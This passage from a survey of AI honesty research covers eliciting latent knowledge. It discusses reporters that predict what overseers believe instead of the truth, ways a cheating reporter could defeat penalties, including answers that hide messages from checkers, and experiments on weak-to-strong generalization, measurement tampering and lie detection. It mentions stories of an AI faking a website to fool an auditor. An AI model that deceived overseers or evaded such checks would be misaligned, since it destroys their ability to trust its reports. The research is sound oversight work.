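However, what people will believe is sometimes settled before what is true. Suppose a robber tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Just after the tampering, it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber may or may not take it. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training questions,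 training may favour it, and the reporter will then miss exactly the thefts that the developers want to catch.

Developers could also penalize a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. A translator is specific to one predictor. To tell whether there is a diamond in the room, for example, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would be meaningless in a different predictor. An approval predictor needs only the variables that represent the footage, so it works with any predictor that stores footage in the same way. Developers can't count all the predictors a reporter works with, so they would estimate the number by searching for simpler predictors that still fit the reporter's answers.

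A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by memorizing the right predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other. Memorizing a complicated predictor would take many bits, but the Game of Life predictor has only a few rules. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the predictor takes 1,000 bits, imitating a person takes 100,000 and translation takes a million. The cheating reporter needs about 101,000 bits, roughly a tenth of what the accurate one needs, and it also works with only one predictor.

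### Consistency across inputs

An approval predictor selects each answer separately for how convincing it is, so its answers may look odd when compared. For example, it might report tampering in a scene where people could see it, but deny tampering in a nearly identical scene where they couldn't.

Suppose the SmartVault stops a robber 1 percent of the time and tampers with the camera another 1 percent of the time. Some of its plans repeatedly access one location in memory. The predictor correctly assigns these plans a 49 percent chance of tampering. People can see the memory access but think it makes no difference. When the SmartVault uses such a plan, the diamond looks safe about half the time.

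An accurate reporter gives tampering a 49 percent chance and a successful defence a 1 percent chance. The two are independent, so both happen about 0.5 percent of the time. An approval predictor interprets the footage, in which the diamond often looks safe, using a human model that treats tampering and a successful defence as equally rare. It therefore gives each about a 25 percent chance, but it almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the footage. If its reports of the two were independent, it would report both about 6 percent of the time. Developers could penalize a reporter for suspicious negative correlations like this one.

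A bad reporter could start from the approved answers and adjust them until the correlations disappear. It would have to compute the direction in which people misjudge the footage, which would be slow if it had to run the full predictor many times. But a model only twice as large as the human model might detect many of the errors that the full predictor would reveal. If the predictor is a trillion times larger than the human model, running this intermediate model would take very little computation compared with translation.

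Christiano and colleagues suspected that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would determine the truth. They were less sure that cheating would always be faster than translating, and thought that some check might let translation use much less computation than cheating. The details of a check matter a great deal. For example, the earlier write-up on the Game of Life considers training a translation so that the translated world changes as humans expect. A translation that turns every situation into an empty grid would pass this check, because an empty grid stays empty.

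### Using imperfect penalties

Penalties that fail in the worst case may still help in practice. If Christiano and colleagues had a powerful AI and little time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. An approval predictor is unlikely to report tampering that people can't see, so even one alarm deserves attention. The developers would need only one reporter to detect each problem, and would not have to know in advance which penalty works. The method fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing.

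A penalty that favoured the accurate reporter would also make mistaken labels easier to deal with. If an accurate reporter can learn from 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 may be low enough, but if it needs a billion, the rate has to be below about one in a billion. Developers might not have to check every label that carefully. They could find the few labels that most affect a reporter's answers on questions where the two policies disagree, and recheck or remove them.

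### Two-headed training

Christiano had earlier tried to remove the complexity gap itself. In his invented example, an accurate policy takes N + 10,000 bits to specify and an approval predictor takes N + 1,000, where N is the length of the world model. The translation repeats much of what the model of people already contains, so he proposed specifying the translation first and inferring much of the model of people from it.

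The trained model has one world model and two outputs, called *heads*. One head translates the world model into an accurate answer, and the other predicts what a person would say. Training fills in the model's parameters in two stages. The first stage specifies both heads and half the world model, but nothing about how people answer questions. It takes

N/2 + 10,000 + 1,000 = N/2 + 11,000 bits.

The second stage fills in the rest of the world model, including the people, on the condition that the two heads agree on the training questions. We can picture it as drawing the missing half at random, over and over, until the heads agree. Most random models of people would use words in ways that make no sense, so agreement is extremely rare. Christiano supposed that a random model of people is as unlikely to use language correctly as a random translation is, which gives agreement a probability of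 2^(−10,000). Knowing that the heads agree therefore saves

−log₂(2^(−10,000)) = 10,000 bits,

and the whole model takes

(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000 bits.

This is the same as the approval-prediction policy on its own. Under a simplicity prior, the odds in favour of approval prediction fall from 2^9,000:1 to 1:1.

One reader thought the saving should be 9,000 bits, the difference between the two heads, which would leave the model 1,000 bits too long. Christiano replied that the 1,000 bits specify how to look up what a person says, and that this does not affect how often random people would answer correctly.

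The saving can't exceed the complexity of the accurate head, because a model could always ensure agreement by building a copy of that head into the people it models, which would add no more complexity than the head itself. Christiano therefore expected this step only to remove the bias toward approval prediction, and he needed something else to create a bias toward accurate prediction. He also needed a practical substitute for the second stage, because drawing half a world model at random 2^10,000 times is infeasible. He hoped gradient descent could approximate that stage by adjusting the two groups of parameters in turn.

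### Simple and complex labels

To favour the accurate policy, Christiano added a second way of producing labels. In the simple process, a person at the scene answers the question. In the complex process, the developers collect camera footage, ask many people, get help from AI systems and then make their best judgment. They can also use the complex process to label hypothetical situations, such as one where somebody has blackmailed the person at the scene.

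The developers use a small data set on which the simple process gives correct answers, and a large one that adds some cases where the complex process corrects the simple one. The two heads have to agree only on the small data set, but the head that gives the final answers has to fit the large one. That head can't just predict the simple process, which makes mistakes on the added cases, but it might still predict the complex process. Christiano supposed that predicting the simple process takes 1,000 bits, predicting the complex process takes 2,000 and translation takes 10,000.

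| What the answering head does | What the other head does | Bits for both heads | Bits saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translates | Predicts the simple process | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| Translates | Predicts the complex process | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Translates | Translates | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| Predicts the complex process | Predicts the simple process | At least 2,000 | Under 1,000 | Over N + 1,000 |
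| Predicts the complex process | Predicts the complex process | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |
| Predicts the complex process | Translates | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |

The pair in the top row is the shortest, and its answering head is accurate. This result requires both the better labels and the two heads. With only the better labels, the accurate policy would take N + 10,000 bits, which is longer than the N + 2,000 bits for a model that predicts the complex process. With only the two heads, accurate prediction would just match the alternative in length.

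The result also depends on what Christiano called a "somewhat-heroic set of assumptions". The complex process must be harder to predict than the simple one. He thought this most likely if the complex process uses AI assistants as large as the model, which the model can't easily simulate. For the fourth row to hold, the two labelling processes must agree with each other fairly often in a random world, so that a model can't save many bits by requiring them to agree. The small data set must also be rich enough to determine how people use language, even though it contains only questions that the simple process gets right.

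### The problems Hubinger found

Evan Hubinger, who worked on the proposal with Christiano, examined it in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. Most of the problems he found come from the agreement condition. This condition lets a model save bits by requiring two outputs to match, but the model doesn't have to use those outputs to compare an accurate answer with a human one. The model can use them to impose any condition it can describe in a few bits.

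For example, an approval predictor could require its world model to be free of contradictions, which would save bits on every part of the model that this requirement determines. An accurate model could require both this and agreement between its heads, but the two savings may overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ruling out contradictions already determines 4,000 of the 10,000 bits needed for language. Agreement between the heads then saves only the other 6,000, so the accurate policy is again more complex than the approval predictor, by 4,000 bits.

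A more damaging version uses the training data. If each input is a video, the model can require its world model to predict the second half of every training video from the first. That might determine most of the world model, including how people use language, so agreement between the heads would save almost nothing more. Hubinger considered this probably the most fatal attack on the original proposal.

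Hubinger tried to repair the proposal by extending the condition from the data set to all possible inputs. But people can't answer every question correctly, so the heads should have to agree only on questions that people would understand. The model can exploit this by filling in people who understand nothing, which Hubinger called "humans with rocks for brains". The heads then never have to agree, so all the savings disappear. He thought this was basically fatal to the repaired version, unless developers could find a simple way to pick out basic factual questions without using the model of people.

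The model might also save bits by making the people represented in it avoid complicated situations. Predicting what someone would do after living for a million years takes a lot of information. If these people always choose not to live that long, the heads no longer have to agree about it, and no training example contradicts the change.

Another problem is that the calculation assumes training puts the correct half of the world model into the first stage without increasing the penalty. Whether this holds depends on how the prior treats the two groups of parameters. A penalty on squared parameter size favours spreading the same computation evenly over as many parameters as possible, which might divide the model differently. A penalty proportional to parameter size would not have this effect. Hubinger thought that a suitable architecture might solve the problem.

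Christiano and colleagues later generalized the idea that a translation should save at least as much complexity as it adds. Suppose a predictor represents the world as quarks. The reporter could contain just a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle, and training would search for the arrangement of quarks that fits. These facts might take fewer bits than everything people know about diamonds. But the search must exclude functions that detect what people would think is a diamond, and Christiano and colleagues did not know whether a simple rule could exclude them.

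### The ELK prize

In its 2022 contest, the Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. A prize meant that a proposal got past every counterexample the organization had published by then, not that it solved ELK. The organization described new counterexamples to the winning families of proposals.

One family of proposals that received honourable mentions would reward varied answers. A reporter that predicts approval bases its answers only on the footage, so developers could reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

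A bad reporter can defeat this by using the predictor's state as a random seed, a number that determines a computer's random choices. It works out which events a person would consider possible given the footage, then uses the seed to pick one. If people would give a theft a 10 percent chance, the reporter says the diamond is gone in about 10 percent of such cases, whether or not anybody took it. Its answers vary with the predictor's state but contain no information about the diamond. On training questions where the footage leaves no doubt, every possible event leads to the same answer, so the reporter makes no mistakes. Choosing at random adds little to the work of imitating a person, so the reporter can still be simpler and faster than a translator.

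Some prizewinners would instead reward answers that help another AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. Random answers are harder for that AI to use. But a reporter could pass on hidden information through its choice of words, or through its answers to questions that people can't settle. Even if developers restrict the wording and check for consistency, the reporter may still have some freedom in its answers. The Alignment Research Center gave the example of a reporter that invents events on the dark side of the moon to encode a message.

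Another prizewinning idea was to require a reporter's answers to change gradually. Suppose that, in successive attempts, a robber takes one second to put up a fake screen, then half a second, then a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames of the video. An approval predictor answers that the diamond is gone in every attempt people can see, then switches to "safe" at the first one they can't. An accurate reporter gives much the same answer throughout. However, it is hard to measure how much the world has changed. If a predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting "not" barely changes its internal state but may reverse what it represents. Accurate answers would then have to change suddenly too.

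A third group of prizewinners proposed training reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors. The first predictor may be simple enough that translation is the easiest policy, and each later reporter would need only a small update. This resembles the view that a model which learns honesty early will keep it. The counterexample is a predictor that develops a second way of representing the world, as when a Game of Life predictor that tracks cells begins to also track moving objects. At first the new representation hardly affects the predictions, but the reporter must learn an entirely new mapping to translate it. Adding an approval predictor for that part may be simpler, which would produce a reporter that answers accurately about some things and not others.

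*ELK Proposal* describes a later design that would make the predictor do part of its thinking through a frozen imitation of a human mind. The predictor would have to describe the situation to the imitation in human terms to get useful work out of it. Hubinger's counterexample is a predictor that shows the imitation what additional, imaginary cameras would record. This would help in training, but a theft might fool the imaginary cameras too. *ELK Proposal* gives a 90 percent chance that every simple design has a counterexample.

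Christiano and colleagues were more optimistic in 2021, when Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at about 50 percent. Most of their counterexamples assume that imitating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. Where that assumption is false, a penalty on complexity or time may already favour the accurate policy.

### From penalties to reasons

Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. Suppose that when a reporter says the diamond is in the room, it usually says the same about the next minute. One explanation is that the predictor has a variable for the diamond's presence at each minute, and each variable strongly influences the next. Another is that the reporter searches for a story that people would find consistent. Penalizing the second kind of explanation would favour accurate prediction,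 but Christiano and colleagues could not say precisely what counts as an explanation.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* uses a similar idea to raise an alarm. Developers would find out why a model normally does well, then look for cases where it seems to do well for a different reason. In the vault, the camera normally shows a diamond because light from a diamond reaches it, but a fake video would produce the same picture in another way. The alarm would not require developers to translate everything the predictor knows, since it only has to detect that the usual explanation no longer applies.

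The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is one researcher's personal account of how the programme has changed since then. Nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it is now an optional part of the plan, mostly set aside for now. ARC works mainly on estimating a model's behaviour from its parameters, without assuming that the model will behave similarly on new and old inputs.

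An example from number theory illustrates the difference. Each whole number up to 2^30 scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Ordinary sampling scores m of the numbers and assumes that the rest have the same average, so it divides the sum of the m scores by m. The alternative starts from an argument that the scores should balance out to zero and adjusts the total only for the numbers it has examined, so it divides the same sum by 2^30. The argument could be wrong, but the estimate doesn't assume that the unexamined numbers resemble the examined ones.

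That property is attractive here because, with approval prediction, a model's behaviour on examined questions is no evidence of its behaviour on the rest. The organization's *Matching Sampling Principle* is the conjecture that, for any architecture, some estimate of this kind does at least as well on average as sampling. The organization's researchers have an algorithm that beats sampling for simple neural networks with random parameters. Trained networks contain structure that random ones lack, so they plan to record this structure as it appears during training and use it to correct the estimates. Developers could then estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it to lower that number.

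The plan still needs a definition of good behaviour. According to the account, developers must learn to distinguish the goal "make the world good" from the goal "make the user think the world is good", and this is the most neglected part of the agenda. Even with better estimates, developers would therefore still need to specify accurate answers in a way that excludes merely approved ones.

### Scientist AI

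Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues try to get honest answers by changing both the training data and the objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes their design, Scientist AI, as an AI without goals that infers hidden causes and gives answers "not tainted by self-motivated intentions". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a formal argument for Scientist AI's main component, a Predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true.

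The training data distinguish facts from claims. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company says its product is safe. The data record that the company said so on a certain date, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the product is safe. Only direct measurements, computations and proven statements enter the data as facts. Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning it never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people receive its answers.

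Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers approximate the probabilities that follow from its prior and data, without regard to the answers' possible effects. An honest Predictor can still be wrong. The design removes the reward for pleasing evaluators, and recording opinions as opinions reduces the incentive to repeat them as facts.

But a model can learn to predict approval without having a motive to do so. When nobody can check the statement "The diamond is in the vault", the Predictor might interpret it as a claim about the diamond or about what a careful inspector would record. Both interpretations fit every case in which inspectors are right. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that factual wording alone doesn't determine a statement's meaning, and that the wider pattern of evidence has to do so. If the evidence fits both interpretations, the Predictor's answer depends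 on how much weight the prior gives each, so it again matters which is simpler.

Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems without goals, such as Scientist AI, but they don't work through its design. One of them, Francis Rhys Ward, is also an author of the 2026 paper on the Predictor. Their theorem for flawless feedback covers training that doesn't favour any policy over others with the same score. Bengio and colleagues could answer that their method does favour some policies, because it aims at the probabilities implied by a particular prior. That answer works only if the prior favours the intended interpretation. The theorem on predictable mistakes would be relevant if data preparation regularly recorded some kinds of falsehood as fact.

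Bengio and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They argue that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, that such patterns are rare among possible Predictors, and that training does not directly favour them. Approval prediction is a hard case for this argument because one short rule would make the Predictor miss every theft that people can't detect. The proof also measures danger by the probabilities the Predictor is supposed to learn, so it would not count a failure where those probabilities themselves reflect the inspector's view. Bengio and colleagues specify what the separation of facts from claims must achieve but do not give a complete algorithm for it, so researchers do not yet have a finished design for testing which interpretation a Predictor would learn.

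## Experiments that train models on easy or mistaken labels

Researchers can indirectly study questions they can't check by choosing questions whose answers they know and training a model as if they didn't. Christiano proposed such a test in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), and researchers have since run several experiments with a similar structure.

### Christiano's proposed test

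In Christiano's example, a language model has learned to predict sentences in both English and French but has seen few translations. Developers train it to answer English questions about French sentences, acting as overseers who can look up grammar and word meanings but can't judge tone, such as whether a speaker is angry or sad. The model already uses tone to predict what comes next in a French text. The experiment tests whether a model that has learned to report its information about grammar and word meanings will also report its information about tone. Bilingual judges score the answers. Some categories may be harder than others, so Christiano suggested comparing the model with one whose training included the held-out category, in this case tone.

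Accuracy alone would not show which policy the model had learned. Suppose a French speaker says "Quel génie !" ("What a genius!") about a man who has locked himself out of his house. The speaker is mocking him, but an overseer with only a dictionary would expect the answer to be admiration. The judges therefore have to count how often the model gives the overseer's answer as well as how often it is right.

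Christiano guessed that training on grammar and meanings alone would not be enough to get good answers about tone. A model asked whether an author is angry or sad might reply that "en colère" means "angry". Overseers can see that this is a bad answer without knowing the tone, so he proposed also rewarding answers about tone for being plausible. The remaining models would either answer truthfully or make up plausible answers. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50 percent.

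In the comments on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, a critic put the chance of a negative result above 80 percent. The critic argued that answers can pass plausibility checks whether they are completely honest, coherent but often false, or anywhere in between. Christiano replied that keeping a false account coherent takes a lot of work, so after enough checks, answering truthfully may be the easiest policy left to learn. They agreed that a negative result would count against relying on generalization, but not against giving overseers better help.

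Christiano did not expect models like GPT-3 to learn approval prediction, and thought they would fail for more ordinary reasons first. If those models generalized well, his main reason to be pessimistic about generalization would be that more capable models might learn approval prediction. He also worried that the test might be too easy for a language model, because honest answers about French resemble text it has already read and convincing bluffs about French do not. To avoid this, he suggested testing a model that plays the computer game StarCraft and has never read about it.

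### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human overseer with a small language model. They worked at OpenAI with pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had used about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. To find out what the larger model could do, they also trained a copy of it on correct labels. They then calculated

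gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is a test score and the ceiling is the score of the copy. If the supervisor gets 60 percent right, the ceiling is 90 percent and the student gets 75 percent, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none of it.

The tasks were 22 sets of language questions with two possible answers, chess puzzles, and predicting which of several ChatGPT responses people preferred.

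| Task | Gap recovered | With larger students |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20 percent even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50 percent for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and up to 40 percent or more when student and supervisor are close in size | Falls |
| Human preferences | About 10 percent, and almost never over 20 percent | Improves little |

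Burns and colleagues improved some of these results with simple changes. They added a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer, even where that answer contradicts the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on language questions from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. Separately, they trained a series of gradually larger models, each on labels from the one before, much as some entrants in the ELK contest had suggested. This helped with chess, made little difference on language questions and did not help with predicting human preferences.

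The gap recovered measures accuracy, which can hide a lot of copying. On a question with two possible answers, a student's accuracy is

a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − e),

where a is the supervisor's accuracy, c is the share of correct labels the student agrees with, and e is the share of mistaken labels it agrees with. Suppose the supervisor is right 70 percent of the time. A student that matches every correct label and copies two-thirds of the mistakes gets 80 percent right. So does a student that matches six-sevenths of the correct labels and copies only one-third of the mistakes.

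Burns and colleagues measured how often the students agreed with their supervisors. The students agreed more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have repeated some of the supervisors' mistakes. Larger students repeated fewer of them, even though they had more capacity to learn the supervisor's errors and nothing in training discouraged it. Part of this decline may reflect greater ability rather than less imitation. When a question has only two answers and the supervisor gets it wrong, a student that also gets it wrong for its own reasons will give the same answer, and larger students make fewer errors of their own.

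The reuse argument applies only to a model that has already learned how its overseers think, so the decline does not contradict it. These students had been trained to predict text written by people, which required little knowledge of how a much smaller language model makes mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic, because human errors will probably be much easier for future models to predict.

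They give the same warning about pretraining, because the text the students had read probably contained questions and answers much like those in the tests. To check whether this mattered, they ran an experiment with images. AlexNet, an older image classifier that is right 56.6 percent of the time, labelled pictures for a student built on DINO, a model that had learned from images without any labels. The student reached 64.2 percent, compared with 74.9 percent when it trained on correct labels, recovering about 41 percent of the gap. Students can therefore improve on their supervisors even without seeing the answers in pretraining. The experiment does not address the other warning, though, because AlexNet's mistakes were no more familiar to the student than a small language model's would be.

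When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, even before it had seen every training example once. The students gave better answers than their supervisors early on, then learned more of the supervisors' mistakes. Stopping training at the best moment, which requires knowing the true answers, increased the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on language questions and 5 on human preferences. A model can therefore learn to answer accurately first and still become less accurate later if the labels contain enough learnable mistakes.

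### Making the mistakes easier to copy

Burns and colleagues tested how much the kind of mistake matters by training simple classifiers on SciQ, a set of science questions. The classifiers used numerical features computed for each question by a mid-sized language model. The supervisor could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce every label the supervisor gave. The student did little better than the supervisor. When the researchers instead made the labels wrong at random, at the same overall rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

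They also combined the two kinds of mistake by adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the random errors. It had learned to ignore the random errors but kept the systematic mistakes, as Friedl and colleagues' distinction between noisy and learnable mistakes would suggest.

In another experiment, the researchers made the supervisor's labels very easy to copy by adding to every question a sentence that gave the label as someone's opinion and asked what the model thought. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent. With the extra reward for confidence, it fell from about 80 percent to 4.6 percent and varied widely between tasks.

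This is good evidence for one part of the reuse argument. The labels contained the same mistakes with or without the added sentence, so the difference came from how easily the students could find out what the supervisor had said. When that took almost no work, they copied nearly everything. But a sentence that states the supervisor's answer is much easier to use than knowledge about people somewhere inside a world model. Copying also lowered the loss, because some labels were wrong. To test whether ease of copying is enough by itself, researchers could keep the added sentence but train only on questions the supervisor got right. The two policies would then have the same loss, as in Christiano's original argument.

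### Correct labels on easy questions

Training on easy questions with correct labels removes the advantage that approval prediction gets from mistaken labels. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, which a chess website rates for difficulty based on how often people solve them. They trained models to predict the best first move in puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1,300, then tested them on puzzles rated at least 2,000. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more. On the hardest puzzles, they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

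This result could mean that the models learned to predict approval, playing the move a weak player would expect, or that they simply didn't learn to solve hard puzzles. The test can't distinguish these explanations because it only counts how often a model finds the best move. Researchers would have to check whether the wrong moves are the ones weak players tend to choose.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested many more kinds of generalization in *Generalization Analogies*. They trained *reward models*, which judge responses and can supply the ratings for training other models, to choose which of two responses follows an instruction better. These were based on the language model LLaMA-30B. For each of 69 pairs of example sets, they trained a reward model on one set and tested it on the other.

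The models generalized well in many of these tests. A model trained on easy visual puzzles got about 75 percent of much harder ones right, and one trained on Python programming got 84 percent of questions about American history right. Random guessing would score 50 percent. These results might suggest that the models had learned a general idea of following instructions.

In other tests, following the instruction conflicts with another rule that would have worked in training. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks and to avoid capitals, even though writing in capitals would earn $100. The models often preferred responses that earned the money. They also preferred correct answers when the instruction was to give wrong ones, and responses that repeated common human reasoning errors. Larger models generalized better in the ordinary tests, but on average they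 did no better in the tests with such a conflict.

Clymer and colleagues found that the models' choices resembled those made by picking whichever response was more predictable to the original language model, a rule that needs no training on instructions. The trained models agreed with this rule on 70 percent of test examples and were right on 66 percent. They made many of the same errors as the rule, and larger models shared more of them. The researchers were not sure why. They found only weak evidence that training had taught the models to use predictability as a cue, and suggested that features common in pretraining text might be especially easy for the models to learn.

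This suggests that models can learn a policy other than accurate prediction or approval prediction. An overseer who gave the instruction about capitals would not approve of a response that ignored it, so the models' errors don't fit approval prediction well either. The models had learned some other rule that happened to match the labels in training. A model's wrong answers are therefore weak evidence for approval prediction unless they match the answers its overseers would give.

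The researchers collected 15 of the hardest tests into a benchmark called GENIES. They scored each training method by how much it improved on the rule of picking the more predictable response, as a percentage of the model's demonstrated ability. The highest possible score was about 48 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 4 percent, although it reached 94 percent accuracy when the training and test examples were of the same kind. The models evidently could do these tasks but did not apply that ability. The best method, which uses the model's internal activations, scored 12 percent and was close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 tests.

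A language model could do well on all of these tests by imitating human judgment, as Clymer and colleagues note, so success would not establish that it was following the accurate-prediction policy. They suggest looking at tasks where language models already outperform people, because imitation would lead to worse answers there.

### A vault written in Python

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the SmartVault into a programming problem. Each example is a short Python program in which a vault starts with a diamond inside, and a protector and a robber then take several actions. Three measurements then record how shiny the shiniest object in the vault is, how hard the hardest one is, and whether the printed list of contents includes "Diamond". In one program, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the vault's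 code so that the other two measurements always look right. The robber then takes the diamond, but all three measurements indicate that it is still there.

The researchers trained a small model to predict the measurements, which it did well even when they were misleading. They then tried to turn it into a detector for the diamond without giving it the diamond's location in any difficult case. They had 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements were always accurate, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In a tenth of the untrusted programs, all the measurements were positive although the diamond was gone.

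This design separates the policies better than weak-to-strong training does. The labels on the trusted programs are correct, so both policies fit them equally well. The model was also trained to predict the measurements, so it can predict what an overseer who relies on them would believe. The researchers scored each detector by how often it rated a program with a real diamond above one with faked measurements. A detector that tracked the diamond would do this every time, while one that tracked only the measurements would do it about half the time, because the measurements look the same in both programs.

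Training on the trusted programs alone corresponds to the naive training strategy. Four other methods did much better. One used signs inside the model that it was predicting disagreement among the measurements, based on the idea that failed attempts at tampering leave traces. Roger and colleagues write in one place that no method came close to a detector trained on the true answers, but in another that four methods nearly matched it. Either way, the model contained information about the diamond that training on trusted examples alone did not extract well.

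They also tested the methods on three other datasets. One contained stories, written by GPT-4, about an AI system that has to reach a profit target. In some of them, the system fakes its bank's website to fool an auditor. Detectors that used the model's internal activations and were trained only on trusted stories rated fake successes above real ones more often than not. A detector that followed the auditor would do better, scoring about one-half. The researchers had deliberately included stories with real profits made by hacking and forgery, so perhaps the detectors treated signs of crime as signs of failure.

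In another set, the model had to tell whether a program that passed every test shown was correct. No method did better than the simplest ones. The model was also poor at predicting the test results, so it may not have known which programs were wrong. If it didn't know, its failure to report them is not evidence of which policy it learned.

The researchers generated the vault programs themselves, so the truth in them did not come directly from pretraining text. But they also wrote the tampering by hand and did not train any system to evade the detectors. A planner that searches for actions with good measurements might find tampering that leaves fewer traces. The overseer is also much simpler than a person. A model learns much less about how people would judge a situation from predicting three measurements than from reading millions of documents.

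### Telling the model who is judging

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes a way to use flawed feedback without hiding its flaws from the model. Each training example includes a written description of its evaluator. After training, developers describe an ideal evaluator and ask the model for the response that evaluator would want.

In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on articles with one of four political slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each training prompt named the article's slant. After training, they asked the model for unbiased writing. For comparison, they trained one model with prompts that didn't name the slant and another with the named slants shuffled so that they no longer matched the articles. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the responses treated both sides of an issue evenly.

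| Model | Even-handed responses |
|---|---|
| Trained without descriptions | 49.8 percent |
| Trained with shuffled descriptions | 49.4 percent |
| Trained with correct descriptions | 64.8 percent |
| Before training on slanted articles | 82.0 percent |

Correct descriptions prevented a little under half of the damage that the slanted articles did. The original model scored higher, but it also refused requests much more often. Adding shuffled descriptions did not help, so the result depends on what the descriptions said. A related model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the training articles, and the researchers acknowledge that the judge might favour that style. The experiment also doesn't test whether a model reports the truth, because no single article is correct. Unbiased writing falls between the progressive and conservative examples, while an overseer who can't be fooled would be better than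 any the developers can provide.

The other experiment used questions that have correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. Its reward depended on a number s, which measured how much the evaluator liked agreement. Apart from some technical adjustments, the rewards were as follows.

| User's answer | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
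|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt described the evaluator's suggestibility. Afterward, the researchers told the model that the evaluator was not suggestible at all, a level not used in training. The *false-positive rate*, or how often the model accepted wrong answers, was 21.6 percent, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained without descriptions. Accuracy rose from 51.5 to 73.8 percent. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to respond strongly to the description, but in the other three it kept accepting wrong answers much as the original model had.

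The model must have been able to add single digits, so the experiment shows that describing evaluators can bring out knowledge that a model otherwise fails to report. But part of the training already rewarded accuracy. When s was 0.6, rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 and accepting it earned 0.6. When s was 1.4, accepting it earned more. The model could learn from the descriptions when to be accurate, then extrapolate slightly to an evaluator who was less suggestible than any in training. If no evaluator can check a question, training can't reward the right answer for being right, so the model has no such pattern to learn.

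The method also relies on approval prediction rather than accurate prediction. It teaches the model to give each evaluator the answer that evaluator would reward, then asks it to answer for an evaluator who should reward only the truth. Whether the answer is accurate depends on how the model understands that evaluator. In the SmartVault, developers could train a reporter with evaluators who have one, five and ten cameras, then ask what an evaluator who sees everything would say. The reporter might take this to mean someone who knows where the diamond is or someone with a camera in every corner, all of them showing a false picture, because both interpretations fit the training examples.

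### Training directly for honesty

Some researchers try to correct models that already give false answers. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) assembled a set of models that state things they believe to be false. Of the methods they compared, the best were prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception. The success of general examples is encouraging because developers can't write an example for every possible lie. But these tests use cases where the experimenters know that the model is lying, so they don't show what the same training would do if the people who wrote the examples and everyone who checked them shared a false belief.

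*A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems* introduces MASK, a collection of more than 1,000 scenarios that measure honesty separately from accuracy. Larger models were not necessarily more honest, so a model can become more accurate on ordinary tests without becoming more likely to say what it believes when it has a reason not to.

### What makes a policy easy to learn

These researchers found that models learn some rules much more easily than others that fit the same labels. Researchers often explain this by *salience*, which is how prominently a pretrained model already represents the feature a rule depends on. Salience corresponds more closely to distance from the starting parameters than to description length, and none of these researchers measured the length of either policy in bits.

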